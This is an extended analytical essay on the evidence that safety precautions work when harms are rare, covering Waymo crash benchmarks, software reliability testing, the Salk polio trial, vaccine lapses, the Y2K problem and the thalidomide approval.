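Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, built a different benchmark for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the crash reports that self-driving car companies must file with the federal government and counted only crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers hide. Of 736 reports from 2021 to 2024, they counted 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human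 driver. By this measure, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The judgements are subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each, and they counted doubtful cases against the cars.

The two benchmarks differ more than the similar totals suggest. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS uses 1.27. The rates cover different periods, and the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes or for the busier districts where Waymo drives. They also excluded many of Waymo's minor injury reports. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is 90% below the human rate by its own figures and about 76% below by theirs. The conclusion that Waymo's cars injure fewer people therefore holds despite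 a fivefold difference in the benchmark, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentage.

### Whether deaths can be compared yet

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is higher than the RAND figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, a fleet no safer than human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have about a one in three chance of having none.

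Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes at the same rate. If that rate were right for Waymo's streets, one fatal crash would make Waymo's record statistically significantly better than that of human drivers, and two would leave it just short of significance. The rate may well be too high, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Whether Waymo's record is significantly better therefore depends on one or two crashes and on a benchmark that nobody has settled.

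Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the others died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's published figures don't include the Dallas death because they stop in June and don't cover that city. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but when Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it counts crashes regardless of fault for both.

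Serious-injury records from small areas have the same problem. Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, compared with 1.2 expected from its benchmark. A fleet that drove as well as local drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same record.

Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so we could use them to estimate the death rate. This estimate would assume that the software's crashes turn fatal as often as human drivers' crashes do, which may be wrong because the software might crash rarely but more severely.

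### Objections to the comparison

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo or from studies done in partnership with it, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation. The law requires companies to report their crashes but not their miles, so even the IIHS researchers had to use Waymo's mileage. Crash reports can also be incomplete despite the law. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, entered a consent order with regulators after it failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo replies that anyone can download its data and match its crashes to the federal records. A stronger reply is that, to hide an injury rate equal to the human benchmark, Waymo would have to be overstating its miles more than fivefold or omitting more than four fifths of its injury crashes.

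The choice of roads is a more serious limit. The cars drive on streets that Waymo has mapped in advance, its comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Drawing the benchmark from the same districts makes the comparison much fairer, though it can't adjust for the time of day. But we still can't infer how the cars would perform in a snowy city such as Minneapolis in January.

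Some critics object that the human drivers in the comparison include drunk people and people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that the results mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Such braking seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. According to Waymo, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only a quarter of all crashes. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 90% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than for human-driven cars in general. But neither figure compares Waymo with a sober, attentive driver. The IIHS researchers likewise say that beating the average driver doesn't make a car "safe."

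Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since there is nobody inside to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. In the IIHS study, 81% of crashes involving empty Waymos caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments are down by the same 82%.

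The software changes too, and Waymo's record combines the miles driven by every version. In ten weeks, a version drives at most about 40 million miles. That distance would produce about 150 injury crashes at the human benchmark rate and about 27 at Waymo's past rate, so a badly flawed update would soon show up in the injury figures. But even if nobody dies over that distance, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about seven times the rate on American roads in 2013. Waymo replies that it reviews every version before release, which may be a good reason for confidence but is a different kind of evidence from the driving record.

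### Failures too rare to test for

Self-driving cars have to match human drivers, who kill someone about every 90 million miles. An airliner's critical systems have to do much better. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of these systems to be so improbable that engineers usually aim for less than one per billion flight hours.

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that nobody could demonstrate such a figure for software by testing it. Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and we began with no view about which failure rates were more likely. On a standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

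t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the chance is one half. So a thousand failure-free hours give us even odds of another thousand, but only about a 9% chance of another ten thousand. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, we would need to have already seen a billion, which is about 114,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would cut this to 114 years, if the tests resembled real flights closely enough to count as evidence about them.

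Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as mathematical proofs, good engineering practice and several independently written versions of a program, and concluded that none of it could justify such an extreme figure with the methods of the time. A program might well meet the target, but its makers could not know this before putting it into service.

### Adding a clean record to earlier confidence

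The figure of 114,000 years depends on engineers starting with no evidence about the system's safety, but they usually have some. They have reviewed the design, run simulations and perhaps watched an earlier version operate for years. They can use Bayes' rule to include this evidence, but they normally have to state how probable they consider every possible failure rate. Few people can do that honestly, and the result can depend heavily on details they made up.

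Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The engineers make only a limited statement, such as that they are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than some target. The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that makes the clean record least reassuring. In that worst case, the 90% sits exactly at the target, and the other 10% sits just above the limit that the engineers hope to rule out. A clean record multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, as before:

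odds afterwards = odds beforehand × e^(miles × (limit − target))

Researchers including Strigini have applied the method to self-driving cars. Suppose the limit is the RAND figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the target is a tenth of that, and we want 95% confidence that the car's death rate is below the limit.

| Confidence beforehand that the car meets the target | Miles needed without a death |
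|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Someone with good reasons for 90% confidence therefore needs little more than a quarter of the RAND distance, while a sceptic needs almost twice as much. This also better answers the objection about changing software. Miles driven by the old version can't simply be counted for the new one, but they can justify some confidence in it if the change was small.

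A death reduces the confidence that the method can guarantee to zero, because the worst case consistent with the engineers' statement is then that all their confidence was in a car that never kills anyone, which the death has refuted. To avoid this, they have to assume some limit to how safe a car can be. If they assume that no car is more than a hundred times safer than human drivers, engineers who began 90% confident would be at least 99% confident after 275 million miles without a death, but could only be sure of being at least 64% confident after the same distance with one death.

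The method is conservative only about what the engineers did not specify. It takes their 90% as an input without testing it, so a company that chose that number because it wanted to launch would get the same figure of 76 million miles as one that had spent years gathering evidence for it.

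## Randomised trials and withdrawn safeguards

Waymo had to estimate its human benchmark, and people can dispute every adjustment in it. In a randomised trial, researchers create the comparison group by deciding at random who gets the protection, then count the harm in both groups. If the groups are large, they should be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The harm in the unprotected group is therefore roughly what the protected group would have suffered without the protection.

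### The Salk polio trial

In 1954, researchers tested Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in a trial that covered 1.8 million American schoolchildren. Polio is a viral disease that usually causes no symptoms but can paralyse or kill. Earlier tests had shown that the vaccine raised children's antibody levels, but nobody knew whether it would prevent paralysis.

Vaccinating everyone and counting cases would not have shown whether the polio vaccine worked. The statistician Paul Meier points out in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* that American polio cases fell by more than two thirds from 1931 to 1932, when there was no vaccine.

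The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which funded the evaluation, planned to vaccinate second-graders whose parents agreed and compare them with all the first- and third-graders in the same areas. Some health departments objected that doctors would know which children had been vaccinated, which might influence doubtful diagnoses, and that parents who volunteer their children differ from parents who don't. These departments would take part only if volunteers in all three grades received either vaccine or salt water at random, from coded vials, so that neither families nor doctors knew which. Critics of this plan doubted that parents would agree to it, or that it was ethical to inject children with a placebo. In the end, about half the areas used each design.

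Francis (1955), in *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial*, gave these results for paralytic polio:

| Group | Children | Cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas: vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas: salt water | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Placebo areas: others, nearly all without injections | 338,778 | 121 | 36 |
| Observed-control areas: vaccinated second-graders | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
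| Observed-control areas: all first- and third-graders | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |
| Observed-control areas: second-graders without injections | 123,605 | 43 | 35 |

The 200,745 vaccinated children in the placebo areas would have had about 115 cases at the salt-water group's rate. They had 33, so the vaccine prevented about 82, give or take about 24 for chance. Nobody can say which children those were. More than 99.9% of the children who received salt water also escaped paralysis, so the health of any one vaccinated child is almost no evidence that the vaccine protected that child.

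The figure of 82 is also a net figure. The counts would have been the same if the vaccine had protected 87 children and paralysed five. This matters because a few lots that manufacturers released after the trial did cause serious cases of polio, and the trial could not have revealed a fault in lots made later.

### What the placebo group corrected

The children who received salt water had 60% more paralytic polio than the children in the same areas who didn't take part. Someone who compared only those two groups might have concluded that salt water was dangerous. A more likely explanation is that volunteers tended to come from better-off families. In poorer homes, babies often caught the virus while antibodies from their mothers still protected them, and so became immune. Volunteer families may also have reported illness more readily.

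This difference distorted the results of the observed-control design, because its comparison group included children whose parents would have refused the vaccine. In that design, the vaccine appeared to prevent about 63 cases and to be 62% effective, whereas Francis estimated 72% from the placebo areas.

We can roughly correct for this. About 65% of second-graders in the observed-control areas received at least one injection, and those who received none had 35 cases per 100,000. If the first- and third-graders would have split the same way, those whose parents would have accepted the vaccine must have had about 51 cases per 100,000, since the average for both groups together was 46. That raises the estimate of effectiveness to about 67%, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap.

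The other fear, that doctors would favour the vaccine in doubtful cases, does not seem to have come true. Polio without paralysis was the diagnosis most open to this bias, yet its rate in the observed-control areas was 8 per 100,000 among both vaccinated children and controls. So the observed-control design was not far wrong, and its error made the vaccine look less effective than it was. But without the placebo areas nobody could have known that, and Meier thinks considerable doubt would have remained.

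### How rarity defeats a trial

Meier uses an example to explain the size of the polio vaccine trial. About 50 children in 100,000 caught polio each year. If a vaccine prevented half of all cases, then with 40,000 children in each group we would expect 20 cases without the vaccine and 10 with it, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. With 100,000 in each group, we would expect 50 and 25, which is persuasive.

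More generally, let n be the number of people in each group, p the risk without the measure and e the share of cases it prevents. We expect np cases in the comparison group and np(1 − e) in the protected group. The gap between them is npe, and chance typically moves it by about √(np(2 − e)). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the gap has to be about 2.8 times as large as that, which gives

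np ≈ 7.8 × (2 − e) / e²

If the measure halves the risk, np is about 47, so the comparison group must have about 47 cases, however many people that requires.

| Risk during the trial without the measure | People needed in each group | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| 1 in 2,000 (all polio) | 94,000 | 188,000 |
| 1 in 4,000 (paralytic polio) | 188,000 | 376,000 |
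| 1 in a million | 47 million | 94 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.7 billion | 9.4 billion |

The figure in the third row, which is based on Meier's remark that only about half of diagnosed cases were paralytic, is close to the 200,000 children in each group of the placebo trial. The figure in the last row exceeds the world's population. A less effective measure needs more people, and if it prevents only a fifth of cases, every figure in the table rises about sevenfold.

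Even the Salk trial was too small to settle whether the vaccine prevented deaths. Four children in the placebo-controlled areas died of polio, and all four had received the placebo. If the vaccine had no effect on deaths, there was still about a 1 in 16 chance that all four would be in the placebo group.

Researchers can somewhat reduce the number of participants they need by running a trial where the harm is common. Time reported that the organisers of the polio vaccine trial picked 127 areas where polio had been frequent for several years. Researchers can also measure something more common that is supposed to predict the harm, such as low antibody levels, or novices' success at laboratory work in a 2025 trial of AI assistance. But such measures may predict the harm poorly. Meier says batches of vaccine that seemed likely to raise fewer antibodies protected children just as well, although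 Francis thought weak antibody responses were consistent with the vaccine's poorer results against one of the three types of polio virus.

Trials are also harder when the units being studied are large, because there are fewer of them. If a dam has a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year, a trial of a measure that halves this would need 470,000 dam-years of operation in each group. With 10,000 dams in each group, that would take 47 years. For a disaster that would strike the whole world at once, there is only one unit, so there can be no comparison group.

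### Whooping cough in Japan

Once a precaution is in general use, a trial would mean withholding something that probably works. In 1955, experts said they knew things about Salk's new vaccine that they still didn't know about the typhoid vaccine after 50 years of use. But people sometimes abandon a precaution for reasons unrelated to research, and we can then see whether the harm returns.

Japan introduced a vaccine against pertussis (whooping cough) in 1949, and cases and deaths fell. *Vaccine chronicle in Japan* (Nakayama, 2013) reports that Japan suspended the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine after two people died following injections in 1974 and 1975. Japan then brought it back only for children aged two and over, while some children received a version without the pertussis component. Coverage was low, and infants, who account for almost all pertussis deaths, were left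 unprotected.

Reported cases of whooping cough in Japan rose from 206 in 1971 to more than 13,000 in 1979, and hundreds of children died, according to *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)* (Decker and Edwards, 2021). Cases fell again after Japan adopted a new vaccine with milder side effects in 1981.

A 63-fold rise in pertussis cases is not conclusive, because counts can change that much for reasons other than lower vaccination. The disease peaks every few years, and the number of reported cases depends on how hard doctors look for it. In the United States, where school-entry laws kept vaccination rates up, reported cases rose from 1,010 in 1976 to 48,277 in 2012. *Prevention of Pertussis, Tetanus, and Diphtheria with Vaccines in the United States* attributes this partly to better tests, greater awareness and fuller reporting, and partly to a switch to a different type of vaccine. In Alaska, the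 rate rose about 300-fold between 2022 and 2024. *Effectiveness of Diphtheria and Tetanus Toxoids and Acellular Pertussis Vaccine in Children* lists falling vaccination coverage as one of several possible causes, and the 2022 rate was unusually low because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The better evidence is that in other countries too, pertussis rose when vaccination fell and declined after it resumed. In England and Wales, acceptance of the vaccine fell to 25% in the mid-1970s, and major epidemics followed. Sweden suspended its vaccine in 1979 because it seemed to work poorly, and incidence more than quadrupled. Natural cycles could explain this only if they had coincided with both the fall and the return of vaccination in all three places.

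Britain's experience is the most informative about the rejected vaccine, because Britain resumed with the same type. Japan and Sweden switched to a different type, so their recoveries show that vaccinating against pertussis works but not how good the old vaccine was.

Vaccination had also made pertussis unfamiliar. Decker and Edwards note that worries about the vaccine grew especially in countries where young parents and doctors had never seen the disease's effects. The two deaths after injections were reported individually, but nobody could identify the children the vaccine had saved.

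### Measles in the United States

Measles stopped spreading continuously in the United States in 2000. The country has not withdrawn the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine since then, but coverage among kindergartners fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, according to the national health agency, the CDC (2026). *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports coverage of 92.4% in 2025–26.

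| Year | Confirmed US measles cases |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,274 |
| 2020 | 13 |
| 2021 | 49 |
| 2022 | 121 |
| 2023 | 59 |
| 2024 | 285 |
| 2025 | 2,289 |
| 2026, to 24 November | 6,039 |

The last figure comes from Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026). On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the country's elimination status because one strain had been spreading there for at least 12 months.

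Even the number of measles deaths is uncertain. By 1 December the CDC had counted 12 for the year, while state figures added up to at least 15, as Reuters reported in *US CDC reports 12 measles-related deaths in 2026, Wisconsin records fourth fatality* (2026). The CDC had switched from state figures to national mortality data during the year. It counted three deaths in 2025.

A fall in vaccination coverage of less than three percentage points can have a large effect. Such a fall raised the unvaccinated share of kindergartners by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%, and unvaccinated people often live near each other. If each case infects 0.8 other people on average, one imported case leads to about five cases in total, and if each infects 0.95, it leads to about 20. If the average is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until too few people are left to infect.

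But national coverage alone can't explain the yearly figures. It hardly changed between the last two school years, while cases more than doubled. There were also 1,274 cases in 2019, when coverage was about 95%. Travellers also had more chances to bring the virus in. The Americas had 58,213 confirmed cases by mid-November 2026, about 4.5 times as many as a year earlier. By August, PAHO (2026) had counted 31,140 in Guatemala and 12,479 in Mexico.

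Imported cases can explain why outbreaks started, but not why so few of the patients were vaccinated. Nationally, 96% of patients were unvaccinated or had unknown vaccination status. By early December, the Pennsylvania Department of Health (2026) had confirmed 1,771 cases, five of them in vaccinated people. If the vaccine did nothing, and only one in ten people in the affected communities had received it, we would expect about 177 cases among them. The true share vaccinated was probably far higher. Unvaccinated people may mix mostly with each other, and records may miss some vaccinations, but it is hard to see how this could explain such a large gap.

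The count of new cases also understates what the vaccine prevents, because most older Americans are still immune and more people get vaccinated during an outbreak. Pennsylvania's health care providers normally give about 25,000 MMR doses a month, but gave more than 62,000 in October. Before the vaccine existed, measles killed 400 to 500 Americans a year. Estimating how many it would kill now without vaccination requires a model, as does estimating the deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines.

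### Harms that cannot be tried out

A lapse provides evidence only by letting the harm happen. With measles and pertussis, the harm comes one case at a time and soon enough for people to connect it with the lapse. The country survives and can use that evidence to resume vaccination, and the United States can regain its measles elimination status after 12 months without continuous spread. Recovery does nothing for the children who have died, so nobody could justify stopping a vaccination programme just to learn from the result.

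Restoring a safeguard can't undo some harms. Resuming protection won't bring back an extinct species, and a country that dropped its safeguards against nuclear war might not survive to restore them.

Withdrawing a safeguard against a rare disaster would also usually mislead people about whether they need it. In the earlier example, a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.01%. If people removed it for ten years, there would be a 99% chance that no disaster happened. They would probably conclude that they had never needed the safeguard, and continue without it at ten times the risk.

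## Comparing countries that took different precautions

Countries often take very different precautions against the same danger. If one does much less than another and suffers no more harm, that is evidence that the other's precautions were unnecessary. If it suffers much more harm, that is evidence that the other's precautions worked. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised comparison, because the countries may differ in other ways that affect the harm. One country's precautions can also protect another, so a country that did little may have been better protected than it seems. People have used such comparisons to argue that the world overreacted to the year 2000 computer problem, and that the United States was right to keep out the drug thalidomide.

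### The year 2000 computer problem

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. They kept doing so for decades, because few expected their programs to last until 2000. In 2000, a program that put 19 before every two-digit year would treat 00 as 1900. It might then reject a valid bank card as expired or sort new records before old ones. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera calculated that a child born in 1995 was 95 years old, and denied the parents a family subsidy.

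People also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and factory machines. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cited expert estimates that 1% to 3% of the world's embedded chips, which numbered as many as 25 billion, would fail. People most feared that many systems would fail at the same time and bring down others that relied on them.

Nobody knows what the repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a Commerce Department estimate that American government and businesses spent about $100 billion, and a Newsweek journalist's estimate of $500 billion worldwide. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work under the United Nations, estimated that private organisations worldwide spent $200 billion.

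The Senate committee learned of hundreds of failures in the first weeks of 2000, but none caused serious disruption. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes a botched repair that left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. (He also lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, although for the United States the Senate committee reported only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants.)

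The most harmful failure in Thomas's account went unnoticed until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusual number of babies had Down's syndrome. Software in nine hospitals had been getting mothers' dates of birth wrong since January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results, and women at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

### What happened where people did less

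In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money spent on the millennium bug was wasted. Italy's official body for the bug did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of repair considered even that inadequate. Eastern European and poorer countries ignored the problem almost entirely. The American and Australian governments planned to evacuate non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries, and a British body advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. Life in these countries went on as usual when the date changed.

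Small firms offer a comparison within a single country. Surveys had found that many of America's 23 million small businesses were not ready, yet few reported any trouble. Quiggin concluded that most organisations should have fixed faults only after they appeared, a policy he calls "fix on failure". They could have made advance repairs only to the few systems that had to run continuously.

Quiggin thinks this was already clear by mid-1999. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year by then without significant problems. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures.

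That estimate was too confident. A year with no critical failures doesn't show that the rate was zero, and 1999 was a much better test of some systems than of others. An accounting program handles next year's dates in advance, while a chip in a lift may not process them until midnight on 31 December. Still, Quiggin published his doubts in September 1999, when events could have proved him wrong.

### Replies to the sceptics

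One reply is that countries that started late benefited from work others had already done. In 1996, repairing old business software cost one or two dollars a line, and experts expected the price to rise above four dollars by 1998. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that it instead fell to a few cents, because automated tools became very good at the job. Late starters could also learn from earlier tests which machines were safe to ignore. An Italian firm that installed a corrected version of an American program would have been protected even if it spent nothing on the problem.

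Quiggin answers that this doesn't fit the official account, in which organisations had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia didn't also wait and benefit from other countries' work. That is a good question for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools. So we can't infer from Italy's experience what would have happened if nobody had made repairs.

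Another reply is that the countries that did little also relied less on computers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* makes this argument about developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe, and adds that developing countries were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin accepts the argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He also points out that countries with the oldest software should have had the worst problems.

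Italy did more than the sceptics' comparison suggests. Thomas quotes Cooperation Center figures that put Italian spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, about half the $195 spent in the United States. (The Center used telephone lines as a rough substitute for the number of computer systems, which nobody had counted.) Bulgaria is a better example for the sceptics. It spent $2 per line, compared with $318 in Sweden, and the only Bulgarian failure on the Senate committee's list is that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight. But it is also more plausible that Bulgaria had less to lose.

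Organisations in these countries may also have had failures and fixed them quietly. On the official international website, 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had reported some in those countries. The Senate committee's list, which it did not verify, includes court computers that failed in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari whose system erased its 1999 data, and malfunctions at more than 15% of France's small businesses. We can't use the list to rank countries, because a country with many entries, such as Japan, may have been more open about its failures.

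Quiggin has a strong answer to this. If firms fixed their faults so quickly that nobody else noticed, then fixing on failure worked.

### Clocks set forward

The best evidence that the danger was real comes from organisations that tested individual systems before 2000 by setting their clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

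Other tests suggest that such faults were rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers. About 83 used dates, and 4% of those had faults, which is about three controllers, or 0.4% of the total. By late 1999, tests of embedded chips pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, rather than the 2% to 3% that people had projected a year earlier. Among 25 billion chips, that would mean 250,000 failures instead of at least 500 million. Many of those failures would also have been mild. The Cooperation Center says that when equipment in power and telephone networks failed, managers often got incorrect information but the service continued.

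One accident came close to a controlled experiment. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, control software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366 and got zero, which it could not handle. The plant shut down, and some equipment was damaged. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the shutdown in time to take manual control and kept the plant running. The two plants were much more alike than Italy and the United States, so we can be fairly confident that the warning prevented a similar shutdown. The accident is also evidence against Quiggin's argument that earlier leap years had caused no serious problems.

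### What the year 2000 comparison establishes

Judging by this comparison, it is very unlikely that the world would have collapsed without comprehensive repairs. If 2% or 3% of chips had been about to fail, Bulgaria, Russia and millions of small firms would probably have had serious trouble, even with tools borrowed at the last minute.

The comparison doesn't show that repairing critical systems was a waste, because no country in it both relied heavily on computers and left its critical systems alone. Even Quiggin favoured a vigorous effort on those systems. The dispute is about the rest of the spending, such as the extra $98 per telephone line that Americans spent compared with Italians. That money seems to have bought very little, although American systems were more interconnected and may have cost more to repair to the same standard. Officials who approved the spending in 1998 may still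 have decided reasonably, since they had only the higher estimates of chip failures.

Nobody has properly measured the benefits of Y2K precautions. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but its 17-page report on the results did not compare costs and benefits. The National Academies found surprisingly little analysis of the problem done after 1 January 2000. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

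Companies missed a chance to measure what the repairs prevented. Software can be copied, so in January 2000 a company could have run an unrepaired copy of its programs, cut off from real customers, and counted what went wrong. But managers had little reason to want such a test. As Quiggin points out, anyone who had advised waiting would have been blamed for a failure, while those who had recommended full repair could credit the repairs if nothing happened.

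### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that became popular in West Germany in the late 1950s, including among pregnant women with morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it. The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had worked there for a month.

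At the time, a drug won approval automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days, according to Famous Scientists' *Frances Kelsey*. Kelsey and two colleagues found that the thalidomide application had gaps and that the studies didn't support the company's claims. In UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, she recalls that the application was too positive, since no drug could be perfect and free of risk. She kept asking for more data. According to the National Women's History Museum's *Frances Kathleen Oldham Kelsey*, the company visited the FDA about 50 times in 18 months before it withdrew its application in March 1962. By then, doctors abroad had reported many babies with missing or shortened limbs, and thalidomide had been off the German market since November 1961.

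Kelsey refused to approve the drug without good evidence that it was safe, though she had not predicted these birth defects. While she waited, evidence of harm emerged in countries where people were already taking it.

WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 babies affected by thalidomide in Germany and 17 in the United States. The counts are uncertain, and the website A Mighty Girl puts the German total at 5,000 to 7,000. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) reports that England, Canada and Australia, where the drug was also sold, had many cases too.

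This comparison is much more convincing than the one between Italy and the United States. The difference in harm was enormous, and the injuries were unusual enough that doctors could trace them to the drug. German sales protected American babies from thalidomide only by revealing the danger. We can also rule out that Americans were less vulnerable. American doctors had given out samples of thalidomide, and Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that thousands of people took the drug. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* attributes the American cases to these samples and to pills that mothers had obtained abroad.

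The number of cases Kelsey prevented is harder to estimate. The United States had a little over three times West Germany's population, so the German rate would have meant 8,000 to 23,000 American cases. But Germans took thalidomide for about four years. If Americans had started at the end of 1960 and stopped when Germany did, they would have taken it for only about a year, which suggests 2,000 to 6,000 cases. Even this estimate assumes that Americans would have used thalidomide as freely as Germans, who could buy it without a prescription.

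### Patients who die waiting

Delaying a useful drug also causes deaths, but nobody can tell which ones. The death certificates name the disease whether or not the drug would have saved the patient. Critics of the FDA call this problem drug lag.

Delaying a useful drug can harm as many people as thalidomide did. About 1.7 million Americans died each year in the early 1960s. If a drug could have prevented one in 500 of those deaths, delaying it by one year would have led to about 3,400 deaths. Reviewers who approve a harmful drug can expect to see its victims in the newspapers, but if they delay a useful one, probably only its maker will complain. Managers before 2000 were in a similar position, because they risked more blame for doing too little than for doing too much.

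Thalidomide led Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962. They required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, removed the deadline for the FDA's decisions, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what the amendments cost. He gave these average numbers of new American drugs:

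| New drugs per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Others | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

A new chemical entity is a drug with a single chemical formula that nobody has sold before. Most of the other drugs were new combinations of existing ones.

The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the amendments, so Peltzman built a model of how many companies would have introduced. He assumed that they want a certain number of drugs on the market, which depends on recent sales of prescriptions and spending on doctors, and that each year they close part of the gap:

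new drugs this year = k × (drugs companies want − drugs already introduced)

Data from 1948 to 1962 gave a value of about two thirds for k. Peltzman then used the model to project that companies would have introduced 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962, compared with the 16 they actually introduced.

A comparison with Britain supports the same conclusion. Peltzman cites William Wardell's figures, which show that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. At the earlier ratio, Americans would have received more than twice as many new drugs in the later period. Peltzman thinks this comparison understates the effect, because British drugs came mostly from firms that also sold in the United States. If American approval was too expensive, such a firm might not develop a drug at all, and Britain would not get it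 either.

A drop in new drugs is a loss only if some of the missing drugs would have been useful. Peltzman estimated their value from what people bought, and concluded that the lost benefits of effective drugs far exceeded the savings on ineffective ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, reports that Peltzman put the cost in preventable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

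### Objections to Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman fitted his model to only 15 years of data and assumed that the amendments caused any later fall the model couldn't explain. But the thalidomide scandal happened at the same time and could have made companies more cautious without any new law. The British figures partly address this objection, since Britain had the same scandal and more victims, but their baseline is only two years.

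The choice of baseline matters because the number of new chemical entities had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. A Cato Institute article compares an average of 50 a year in 1955–60 with 17 in 1965–70, which makes the fall look steeper by leaving out the low point before the law. Peltzman's average for 1951 to 1962 is 41.5, and his model accounts for nearly all of the drop before the amendments.

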